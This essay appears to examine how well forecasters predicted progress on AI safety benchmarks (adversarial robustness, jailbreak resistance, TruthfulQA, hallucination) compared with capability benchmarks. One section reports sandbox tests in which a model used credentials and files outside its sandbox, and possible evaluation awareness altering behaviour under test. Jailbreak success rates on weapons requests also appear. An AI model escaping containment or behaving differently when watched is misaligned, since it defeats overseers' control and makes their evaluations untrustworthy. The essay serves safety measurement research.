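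FAR.AI attributed the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. Besides training the model to refuse, developers can filter its inputs and outputs and monitor its reasoning before it answers. RobustBench tests a classifier by itself, against attackers who know exactly how it works. Developers have become better at protecting models that run on their own computers, which doesn't require making the models themselves much harder to fool, so the 40-fold increase is compatible with the flat record on CIFAR-10. The progress may not carry over to open-weight models, because their users can remove the outer defenses.

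Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate on requests for help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within 50 attempts at the 1.4% rate and within 12 at the 5.7% rate. In practice, attackers can learn from failures, and developers can ban people who keep trying.

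Most of these measures don't account for how often models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that is meant to do so by measuring whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common kinds of attack.

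### Faster or slower than forecast?

Progress on the robustness of image classifiers has been slower than forecasters expected. The numerical forecast for 2022 was too high, and those for later years very probably were too. The median forecast date for robustness without limits on the attacker has almost certainly passed without anyone achieving it. All three results come from the same slow-moving field, so they are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

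For language models, whether forecasters were too optimistic about robustness depends on what they were asked to predict. Davidad's deadline passed without a solution, and the solution to which Manifold traders gave a 51% chance looks likely to miss its deadline too. Over much the same period, the time needed to break the best safeguards rose from minutes to hours. A forecaster asked in early 2024 how long it would take to find a universal jailbreak in late 2025 might well have guessed too low. "Solved" is a demanding standard, and a field can make rapid progress for years without meeting it. If forecasters had been asked when AI would make no mistakes in mathematics, many would have looked too optimistic about capability as well.

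No scored forecast exists for how much effort a jailbreak takes or how often one succeeds. The tests are also too new and too different to provide a continuous record, since one measures hours, another dollars and a third the share of attempts that succeed. The 40-fold improvement therefore can't show that forecasters underestimated progress on safeguards, but it makes it unsafe to assume that the forecasting errors on CIFAR-10 apply to language models.

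## Forecasts of truthfulness and other safety properties

Truthfulness ought to be a good test of the claim. TruthfulQA counts as a safety benchmark, but its scores rise with general capability, so the three explanations of the contest's results imply different forecasting errors on it. However, no tournament seems to have asked forecasters for a TruthfulQA score. The closest substitutes are a trend line from 2022 and a few crowd forecasts about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact.

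### TruthfulQA in 2021

Lin and colleagues tested their first questions about misconceptions on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed those the model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them, for a total of 817.

The best model, GPT-3 with instructions to be truthful and admit uncertainty, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A single participant with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% of 250 questions truthfully. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative (21% against 87%). A second person checked the answer key on 100 questions and disagreed with it on 7%, so even a perfectly truthful model might not score 100%.

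Larger models did worse, with the largest GPT-Neo/J model 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues had expected something like this, because larger models learn their training text better. That reduces their mistakes in multiplication, but it also makes them repeat more of the superstitions and myths in the text. The researchers suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them bigger.

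That was a prediction of sorts, but it had no number or date. Anyone who extrapolated the 2021 trend would have expected scores to fall as models grew.

### The 48% line

A few months later, in February 2022, Evans, Lin and Hilton (2022) came closest to making a numerical forecast. They compared several newer models, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings of its answers. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, larger InstructGPT models did better than smaller ones. Evans and colleagues drew a straight line through the results for three sizes and extended it to a model with 10²⁰ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a billion times as many as GPT-3. On that line, such a model would score only 48%, compared with an estimated 95% for humans.

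Evans and colleagues didn't believe the extrapolation, since three points covering a hundredfold range of model sizes are weak evidence about a model a billion times larger. They also thought InstructGPT would probably improve faster if its training data grew along with the model.

They were right. GPT-4 scored 60% on the multiple-choice version at its release in March 2023, and the record had reached 80.8% by November 2024, though no model is anywhere near a billion times the size of GPT-3. The comparison is slightly inexact, because researchers in 2022 scored a model by the probability it assigned to each answer, while later testers usually showed it all the options and asked it to choose. That difference could explain some of the gain but is unlikely to explain most of it.

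This is weak evidence against the idea that people overpredict progress on truthfulness. The line gave a score for a model size, not for a date, so it has no signed error. The people who drew it expected it to be too low but gave no number of their own. A forecast of 90% by the end of 2024 would have been too optimistic, but there is no evidence of whether most forecasters would have said 50% or 90%.

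The rise fits the view that the errors depend on whether a score follows general capability. But a forecaster who held that view in 2021 could still have gone wrong, because larger models tended to be less truthful then. Training after the imitation stage seems to account for much of the change. Models trained as chatbots do considerably better on TruthfulQA than models of similar general ability without that training. But even among recent models without it, larger ones tend to score higher.

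### Higher scores without more truthfulness

Some of the gains on TruthfulQA may not reflect greater truthfulness. OpenAI first reported InstructGPT's results using an automatic judge, a small version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had trained on human ratings. When people rated a sample of the answers, the scores were lower. Evans and colleagues suspected that the judge scored answers with caveats too highly. InstructGPT often began its answers with phrases such as "It is difficult to say definitively", and in the judge's training data, answers with caveats had more often been true.

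The multiple-choice version had a different flaw, in that test-takers could eliminate some wrong options by logic alone. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. The options are that it can't, that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and simply that it can. If either religious option were right, the plain "yes" would be right too, but only one option is supposed to be. A test-taker can therefore rule out both religious options and guess between the other two, with a 50% chance of being right instead of 25%.

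In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), combined this rule with another that picks the option least like the rest. He calculated that the two could in theory score 79.6% without using the question. In practice, a program that used a Gemini model to compare the options scored 66.6%, more than GPT-4 had scored when given the questions. Random guessing scores 22.4%.

In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team released a corrected version that pairs one true answer with one false answer expressing the misconception, and keeps the two similar in form and length where possible. The team found that models that did well on the old version also did well on the new one, and that nearly all scored higher on the new one. The team took these results as a sign that models had mostly not been using the tricks, since a model that used the extra options as clues should have done better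 with more of them. The higher scores are weak support, because having only two options also helps a model that guesses.

Some clues to the true answers remained after the correction. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers in the two-option version open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple statistical classifier using only six such features, including length and hedging, correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the worst pairs left 476 of the 790 and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 language models hardly changed, which suggests that the clues had not determined it.

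So the flaw probably explains only a small part of the rise from 2022 to 2024. It would matter more for a forecasting question with loose rules about how the test is run. Lin and colleagues intended the test for models that had seen no sample questions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on the old multiple-choice version after being given 256 worked examples. A forecaster who predicted a lower score would have underestimated the benchmark result, but perhaps not the model's truthfulness.

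### Two crowd forecasts about hallucination

Hallucinations are errors a model invents, such as a citation to a court case that never happened, whereas TruthfulQA was built to catch errors that models learn from people, such as superstitions. Two questions about hallucinations and factual errors opened on Metaculus on June 12, 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. Both compared future OpenAI systems with GPT-4, and they had opposite results.

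Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) was a forecasting question on whether OpenAI would cut hallucinations to a fifth of GPT-4's original level by June 30, 2025. In December 2024, the crowd forecast an 80% chance of this. The forecast had fallen to 10% by the time the question closed, and the answer was no.

The crowd's score shows that the 80% was not a brief lapse. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates

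100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability the crowd gave to what actually happened, and averages this over the life of the question. A forecast of 50% scores zero. The crowd scored −85.7, the same as if it had given a 72% chance of success from beginning to end. With the outcome counted as 0, that is an error of −0.72, and it is the clearest scored case of forecasters expecting too much of a safety property in language models.

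It is still one event, and even a calibrated crowd would see such a failure 28% of the time.

Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked the companion question, *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* The crowd predicted a release on November 16, 2024. The question resolved to May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the improvement came about six months earlier than forecast.

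The crowd's date for a system noticeably more accurate than GPT-4 was too late, while its probability for a fivefold cut in errors was too high. Much the same people may have answered both questions, so the size of the improvement explains these opposite errors better than general optimism or caution does. The smaller improvement needs ordinary progress, while the larger one requires, for example, a model that was wrong 30% of the time to get down to 6%.

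### Betting on a complete fix

The Manifold market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* had vague rules, and its creator gave several versions of them in the comments. In one, the market would resolve no if he could copy somebody's prompt and make a model hallucinate. A reputable report of a 95% reduction in hallucinations would be enough for a yes in another. One trader asked whether the reduction would be measured against GPT-4 at its release, GPT-3.5, or the previous model.

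Another trader pointed out that developers could always reduce false answers by training a model to say that it doesn't know, though the model would then give fewer true answers too. He preferred a system that was right 80% of the time and wrong 0.1% of the time to one that was right 99% of the time and wrong 1% of the time. Whether the first system would count as having "fixed" hallucination depends on the market's rules.

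The market price fell from between 31% and 33% in an early trade to 8% late in the market. Models released in November 2025 still hallucinated, which even the early price had implied was more likely than not.

Forecasts for later deadlines have also fallen. On Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, traders gave a 58% chance in November 2024 and 40% by February 2026. A smaller Manifold market, *AI honesty #1*, is about whether models will have stopped saying ridiculous things out of nowhere by 2027. Its traders lowered the chance from 73% in July 2025 to 40% in March 2026, though the answer may depend on the creator's personal impression.

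The probability of meeting a deadline normally falls as time passes without success, even if the first forecast was sensible. Forecasters may have been too optimistic at first, but these declines alone don't show it. The markets that stay open are also a biased sample, because a market goes to 100% and closes when the event happens. The 2028 market still has two years left to run.

Manifold's open market *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model* requires a leading OpenAI model to decline to answer SimpleQA trivia questions at least five times as often as it answers them wrongly. The model can't have internet access during the test. GPT-5-thinking declined once for every eight wrong answers. The market price was 59%, with only five traders.

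### What executives and critics said

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" on X, and the scientist and author Gary Marcus said he had already offered to bet $25,000 and had received no reply. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model still got things wrong 20% of the time.

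Others were just as confident in the opposite direction. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press article, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*, that the problem "isn't fixable". The following spring, a former Google researcher gave a new date for the optimistic forecast in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). That forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because a problem can be solvable for decades without anyone solving it.

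Whether Suleyman was right depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer. OpenAI designed them to be hard for leading models, so the scores are a poor measure of how often a chatbot errs on everyday questions. The Decoder reported that when SimpleQA launched, OpenAI's o1-preview got the most right, at 42.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, but it declined to answer about a third of the questions. PersonQA, another OpenAI test, tests models on facts about people.

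| Test | Model | Wrong or made-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 36.1% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini (2025) | 75% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini (2025) | 26% |
| PersonQA and SimpleQA | o3 series (2025) | 33% to 51% |
| Summarizing a text supplied to the model | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | about 0.7% |

Suleyman's prediction was wrong on any ordinary meaning of "largely eliminated". The last two rows come from a January 2026 review of hallucination rates that Lenz, a fact-checking site, quotes. They show that models met his generous standard of 20% at summarizing but not on SimpleQA. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, ran an even harsher test in 2023. It gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard false stories circulating online, and the chatbots spread them between 80% and 98% of the time.

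The two small OpenAI models in the table show why progress on hallucination is hard to forecast even with a good test. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of them. o4-mini got slightly more right, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that this kind of scoring is a main cause of hallucination, because standard tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty and developers who aim for high scores end up training their models to guess.

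If that is right, hallucination could fall quickly once developers decide to penalize wrong answers, even if models know no more than before. A forecaster would then have to predict developers' priorities. GPT-5-thinking-mini already declined about twice for every error, which is much closer to the five-to-one target than the larger GPT-5-thinking was. OpenAI could probably reach that target if it accepted a model that declined many questions it could have answered.

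Public predictions like Suleyman's are much weaker evidence about forecasters than the Metaculus question. He gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether his prediction was a confident forecast that failed or a hopeful guess. He settled on a definition only when somebody offered him a bet, and no third party was going to judge the outcome. He was also selling a chatbot at the time, so unlike an anonymous forecaster, he had a commercial reason not to tell customers that it would keep making things up for years.

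Similarly, Crovitz predicted that 2024 would be the year models began to stop making things up, and he runs NewsGuard, which licensed its ratings to Microsoft to make a chatbot more accurate. He was confident partly because of the proposed bet over Suleyman's prediction.

Journalists also repeat bold statements more than careful ones, so a list of failed promises about hallucination can make everyone look too optimistic. People with something at stake, even just play money, were more careful. For example, a Manifold market on Suleyman's own phrase stood at 10%.

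### What surveys ask

Expert surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask many people the same question and record all the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers, asked mostly about capability and the consequences of advanced AI, but some questions covered safety properties. One asked about the traits of AI systems in 2043, such as whether people could trust them to explain their own actions accurately.

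Another asked whether users of the leading systems in 2028 will be able to find out the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not. If users still can't do so in 2028, most of these researchers will have been right, and the disappointing result won't be evidence that people overrate safety progress.

Neither question can be scored yet. The one about 2028 may be hard to score even then, because a system can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and someone will have to decide how to check for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has questions on AI risk, but they concern harms such as losses from cybercrime rather than safety properties such as truthfulness.

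### A safety score that improved quickly

Safety scores can also improve very fast. Anthropic tests whether its models will exploit weaknesses deliberately left in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an AI agent from affecting anything outside it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported fewer escapes in these tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

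That is an improvement of 3.0 in log-odds, more than the 2.6 by which Minerva raised the MATH record in 2022. A forecaster who expected slow progress on safety would have badly underestimated this gain.

She might have been less surprised if the question had asked about the state of the art. Mythos 5.2 improved on the 3.3% rate of another Claude model, Opus 5.5, by only 0.2 percentage points, or 0.06 in log-odds. Most of the apparent jump came from Mythos 5 being unusually bad.

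No known forecast covers this rate, so the drop isn't evidence that forecasters underestimated progress. It shows only that safety scores can improve quickly.

The score may also overstate the change in behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate set of tests in which Anthropic's investigators looked inside the model for signs that it had recognized a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found that this recognition had shaped something the model chose to do. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it made Mythos 5.2 more careful in the sandbox, the rate outside tests could be well above 3.1%, and a forecast of 10% might have been more accurate than the benchmark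 result would suggest.

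## Why the errors might differ

Robust accuracy has not improved since 2024, while the sandbox escape rate of Anthropic's Mythos models fell to less than a tenth of its former level within a few versions. These trends produce forecasting errors only if forecasters expected something else, so an explanation of the asymmetry has to cover both how scores move and what forecasters assume about them. Several explanations cover both without requiring anyone to be too hopeful about safety.

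### Starting level

Many benchmark scores follow an S-curve. They rise slowly at first, then steeply, and flatten out near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for a model's score is

σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of the score are α(*C* − *D*), so when capability rises at a steady rate, the log-odds do too. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year.

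Suppose the scores on two benchmarks each rise by 1 in log-odds every year. One starts at 7%, about where MATH was in 2021, and the other at 66%, about where robust accuracy was. After the first year, a forecaster assumes that each score will keep gaining as many percentage points per year as it just did.

| Year | Low start: actual | Low start: forecast | Error (points) | High start: actual | High start: forecast | Error (points) |
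|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | | | 66% | | |
| 1 | 17% | | | 84% | | |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | +9 | 93% | 102% | −9 |
| 3 | 60% | 37% | +23 | 97% | 120% | −23 |

The forecaster would presumably notice that a score can't exceed 100%, but even if she capped her forecasts there, those for the second benchmark would be 7 and 3 points too high. She would underpredict one benchmark and overpredict the other without any opinion about safety. A ceiling below 100% would make her overprediction larger. If robust accuracy levels off near 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, the same yearly gain, measured against that ceiling, would raise it from 66% to only 79%, 86% and 88% in successive years.

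If this explanation is right, scores should exceed forecasts on safety benchmarks that start low and fall short of them on capability benchmarks that start high. The AI Digest survey provides some support. SWE-bench Verified was the only percentage-scored benchmark in the survey that started above 50%, and the only one that respondents overpredicted. But the MMLU record in July 2022 was 67.5%, slightly higher than the record for robust accuracy, and a year later the MMLU record exceeded both the Metaculus and Hypermind forecasts.

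It is also unclear how well records follow an S-curve. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three shapes to the record scores on five benchmarks. An S-curve fitted best for MMLU and GPQA, with ceilings of 94% and 92%. A straight line fitted best for MATH and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A lopsided S-curve fitted best for HumanEval, a programming test, but its ceiling was an impossible 104%. Each fit used only seven to ten records, and on MMLU the S-curve fitted only slightly better than the straight line.

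The contest's crowd forecast less progress where scores were higher, so it had not made the straight-line mistake. It expected log-odds gains of 0.67 on MATH, 0.29 on MMLU and 0.18 on robust accuracy. The actual gains were 2.6, 0.74 and zero. If robust accuracy had gained as much in log-odds as MMLU, it would have reached about 81%. On an S-curve, a high score gains fewer points each year as it nears the ceiling, but that can't explain why robust accuracy didn't rise at all.

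Models' initial scores on a benchmark probably matter more for how uncertain a forecaster should be. When every model scores near the bottom, as on MATH in 2021, forecasters can't tell from the scores whether the problems are slightly too hard for current models or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Running best and contested best

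A capability record is the highest score among all attempts so far. Further attempts can raise it but can't lower it, apart from the occasional disqualified result. If every attempt were an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *n* attempts would grow roughly as

μ + σ√(2 ln *n*).

The formula gives slightly high values for small numbers of attempts. The expected best result is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for ten attempts, 2.5 for 100, and 3.2 for 1,000. With a standard deviation of 5 points, going from ten attempts to 100 would raise the record by about 5 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 would add a little under 4, even if nobody got any better at building models.

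A robustness record works differently because each defense counts only for what it scores under the worst known attack. If *A*(*d*, *a*) is the accuracy of defense *d* under attack *a*, the record is

max over *d* of [min over *a* of *A*(*d*, *a*)].

The record robustness score rises when a new defense beats it, but it can fall when a new attack lowers the leading defense's score. Suppose the leading defense scores 70% and the runner-up 68%. If a new attack cuts the leader to 64% and doesn't affect the runner-up, the record falls to 68%, although no classifier has changed. A forecaster who assumes the record never falls will tend to forecast too high.

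Losses of this kind used to be very large. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and compared its results with the robust accuracy that developers had originally reported for 49 defenses. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 defenses and more than 30 points for eight. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers got past more than 50 defenses published at leading machine learning conferences by tailoring their attacks to the defense.

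Since AutoAttack became the standard, most score revisions have been tiny. Croce and colleagues show that the classifier leading RobustBench in March 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after one more attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tried a new combination of attacks on the leaderboard's top defenses and lowered one score from 32.06% to 32.02%. The exceptions matter because they tend to involve scores that would have set records. A further attack on one defense kept the contest's June 2022 result at 66.6%, and another kept MeanSparse from taking first place in 2024.

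So this mechanism affected the contest's only safety result. It only requires forecasters to overlook future attacks, not to be especially hopeful about safety. The mechanism explains much less about the capability errors. The best score among similar attempts rises slowly as attempts are added, whereas the top MATH score jumped by 43 points because Minerva was a much better model than earlier ones.

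Records can be fairly predictable when there are enough of them. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* examined world records in 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. The relative size of each improvement followed a regular pattern as records accumulated, and a model based on that pattern made better predictions than assuming the records would not change. The paper found no definitive evidence of such a pattern on machine learning benchmarks, which have much shorter histories.

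The best reported robustness scores may be even less stable for language models than for image classifiers. In image classification, a program can search for the most damaging change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a model may score far higher on an automated test than it would against a determined person. However, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that outsiders will break fewer published defenses than they did for image classifiers, because testing large models costs so much. If that is right, a forecast of a language model's robustness could look accurate only because nobody paid for the tests that would have proved the score wrong.

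### Shared inputs

Scores on MATH and MMLU both improve when someone builds a better language model. *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's review of his own forecasts for June 2023, includes a rough estimate of where that year's progress on MATH came from. Minerva had set the previous record, and a version of GPT-4 beat it.

| Source of the gain on MATH | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Better balance between GPT-4's size and its training data | +4 |
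| GPT-4 being larger than Minerva | +5 |
| More training data than Steinhardt had allowed for | +2 |
| Further training on step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| Less specialized mathematical text | −1 |
| Total | +18 |

The figures are guesses, and the record actually rose by 19.3 points, but more than half of the estimated gain came from making a larger, better-trained general model. The largest single item was partly an accident, because OpenAI's researchers did not intend to teach the model any mathematics. They had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them to get solutions in a tidy format so that they could check each step. Steinhardt inferred that this also raised accuracy, because a similar technique had taken another model from 74% to 82% on GSM8K.

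Steinhardt attributed most of the gain on MMLU to scale. GPT-4 set the record with five worked examples in its prompt, no extra training for the test, and no step-by-step reasoning. The same model therefore accounted for much of the progress on both benchmarks.

The pattern extends well beyond these two. Krakauer found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA. Some of that is because later models were better than early ones at everything. Among the four most recent models, on a smaller set of tests, the share was 64%, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Ho and colleagues likewise found that one capability number per model predicted scores fairly well on most benchmarks with enough data. Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken,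 probably because of what Anthropic chose to emphasize.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 gets little from any of this. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 image classifiers to resist attack and measured how their robust accuracy depended on computing power. The best results followed the formula

accuracy = 50.86 × (training operations)^0.01.

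With an exponent this small, ten times as much computing power multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise a score of 66.6% to about 68.2%. Researchers would have needed roughly 250 times as much to gain the 3.8 points the crowd expected by June 2022. That multiple is very uncertain because the exponent is rounded and the experiments covered only a hundredfold range of computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger classifiers, estimating that matching people on the altered images would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

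Debenedetti and colleagues traced most of the differences between their classifiers to three choices: whether to add artificial training images, which training objective to use, and how large to make the classifier. The artificial images link robustness to the rest of AI because they come from image generators, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that classifiers trained on images from better generators are more robust. But this link is much weaker than the one between new language models and MATH scores.

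If shared inputs explain the errors, scores on benchmarks that depend on the same models should exceed or fall short of forecasts together, whether the benchmarks are labeled safety or capability. Forecasts for TruthfulQA, a safety benchmark that *Safetywashing* found to track capability closely, should then err in the same direction as forecasts for MMLU. The contest results fit this explanation, since the two language benchmarks had the largest positive errors and the video benchmark had only a small one. But in 2025, forecasters underpredicted OSWorld and overpredicted SWE-bench Verified, although many of the same models are tested on both.

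The explanation also accounts well only for the underestimates. Forecasters who underrate the next language model will underestimate progress on every benchmark it improves. They will overestimate robust accuracy only if they also expect progress in language models to carry over to image classifiers, or assume that every benchmark improves at about the usual pace.

### Effort and incentives

Robustness may have improved more slowly than mathematics because it received less work and funding, although the number of papers doesn't suggest neglect. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on images altered to fool classifiers by 2021. Rando and colleagues describe a decade of considerable effort and attribute the slow progress to the difficulty of the problem and to weak testing.

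Bartoldson and colleagues, however, used just over 10²¹ operations to train their record-breaking classifier, even though each step of such training takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. By their method of estimation, the smallest Llama model, a modest language model, took about 4 × 10²² operations, or up to 40 times as many. A developer can also spread the cost of a language model over all its uses, because a model that improves at mathematics also improves at programming and office work. A classifier that resists tiny changes to small photographs has almost no customers to help cover its cost.

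Google also trained a model specifically for mathematics, Minerva, on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. A forecaster in 2021 could have seen that the low score on MATH left plenty of room for such a project to improve it, but would have had trouble guessing when a company would fund one.

Academic incentives may also favor research on attacks over research on defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another group of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. Among cited papers from the three main computer vision conferences, the ratio ranged from 4.6 to 1 to 17 to 1, but several general machine learning conferences had slightly more papers on defenses.

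Zhang suggests that attack papers are easier to publish because an attack has to succeed only once, under conditions the attacker may have chosen. A defense has to hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet, on different models, without making the model much worse. That would slow progress on the contested best, since fewer people would propose defenses and more would try to break them.

These ratios are a rough guide at best. They depend on which reviews Zhang chose, and the most lopsided ratios came from reviews of a particular kind of attack. Companies also have reasons to keep their defenses secret, so published papers may understate how much work goes into defense.

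Developers choose which benchmarks to improve on and which to report. Krakauer notes that laboratories optimize their models against known benchmarks, which raises those scores faster than a forecaster might expect from general progress. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests such as MMLU and SWE-bench, but few report results on safety or fairness tests. According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks in the chapter's table, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

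A forecasting question resolves on the best reported score, which can understate the best model's safety when results are missing. Developers test for safety internally but seldom publish the results in a form that allows comparison. They may also have fewer results worth publicizing, because improving safety can reduce accuracy, as it did in research that Stanford HAI cites.

If effort explains the gap, the gap should narrow or reverse when money moves to safety. Language model safeguards show signs of this, since FAR.AI credited the strongest results to more than a year of investment. But lack of effort explains slow progress better than it explains wrong forecasts. Forecasters could see in 2021 that companies were spending heavily on language models and had little commercial reason to defend CIFAR-10 classifiers. Low effort would therefore have led them to overpredict robustness only if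 they expected more work than took place, or more results from the same work.

### Anchoring, narrow ranges and wishful thinking

Forecasters anchor when they start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little. Let *c* be the current record and *m* the forecast that someone would make without an anchor. Her anchored forecast is then

*c* + *k*(*m* − *c*), with *k* between 0 and 1.

If *m* is right on average, her average error is (1 − *k*)(*m* − *c*), which is positive whenever she has reason to expect progress. If *k* = 0.5, she forecasts a gain of 20 points on a benchmark that will gain 40, so her forecast is 20 points too low. On a benchmark that will gain 4 points, her forecast is 2 points too low. Anchoring can therefore make the error much larger on capability than on safety, but it would make both forecasts too low, so it can't explain why the crowd's forecast for robust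 accuracy was too high.

Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a project that compares AI forecasters with people, gives an example of anchoring. Early in 2025, professional forecasters and bots estimated the chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of the site's forecasting tournament that quarter. The professionals gave 0.7% and the bots 81%. A bot did finish in the top 100. Under Metaculus' scoring formula for yes-or-no questions, a single forecast of 0.7% would score −616, and one of 81% would score +70.

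One professional had pointed out that two of the bots ranked 277th and 299th, and expected them to stay there. Metaculus attributes the error to anchoring too heavily on this poor start. The bots had failed to find their current rank, so they based their forecasts on the general progress of AI. Not knowing the rank seems to have helped in this case, since the bots had no low number to anchor on.

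It is only one question, however, and it comes from a list of the bots' biggest wins and losses. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews four quarterly comparisons, and professionals did better overall in each. Two other questions on the list show how easy it is to attribute almost any miss to anchoring if the anchor is chosen afterwards. Professionals gave a 6% chance that youth unemployment in China would be above 18% in August 2024, and bots gave 62%. The rate had just jumped, and it stayed high. The professionals had paid too little attention to the latest figure because they expected the rate to fall back as it had in earlier years. They also gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, partly because he had attended the previous two, and he didn't go.

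Some anchors would produce opposite errors on capability and safety benchmarks. Forecasters who don't know a benchmark well might start from the usual yearly progress on benchmarks. Their forecasts would then be too low for fast-moving benchmarks and too high for slow ones. The contest crowd expected similar gains on MATH, MMLU and CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the crowd reasoned this way.

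Forecasters' ranges can also be too narrow, but that can't by itself make capability errors positive and safety errors negative. For the MATH record in 2024, Steinhardt and the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had almost the same median forecast (80.7% and 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, the better-informed Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance of a result above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above theirs. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, because most novices underestimate how wide such a range needs to be.

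The last explanation is wishful thinking, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. People who want AI to be safe could overestimate progress on robustness and truthfulness. Unlike the other explanations, wishful thinking would lead forecasters to overestimate progress on a safety benchmark even when scores start low, progress depends on the same inputs as capability, and the work is well funded. It would also help explain confident deadlines, such as Davidad's for solving jailbreaks and Suleyman's for solving hallucination.

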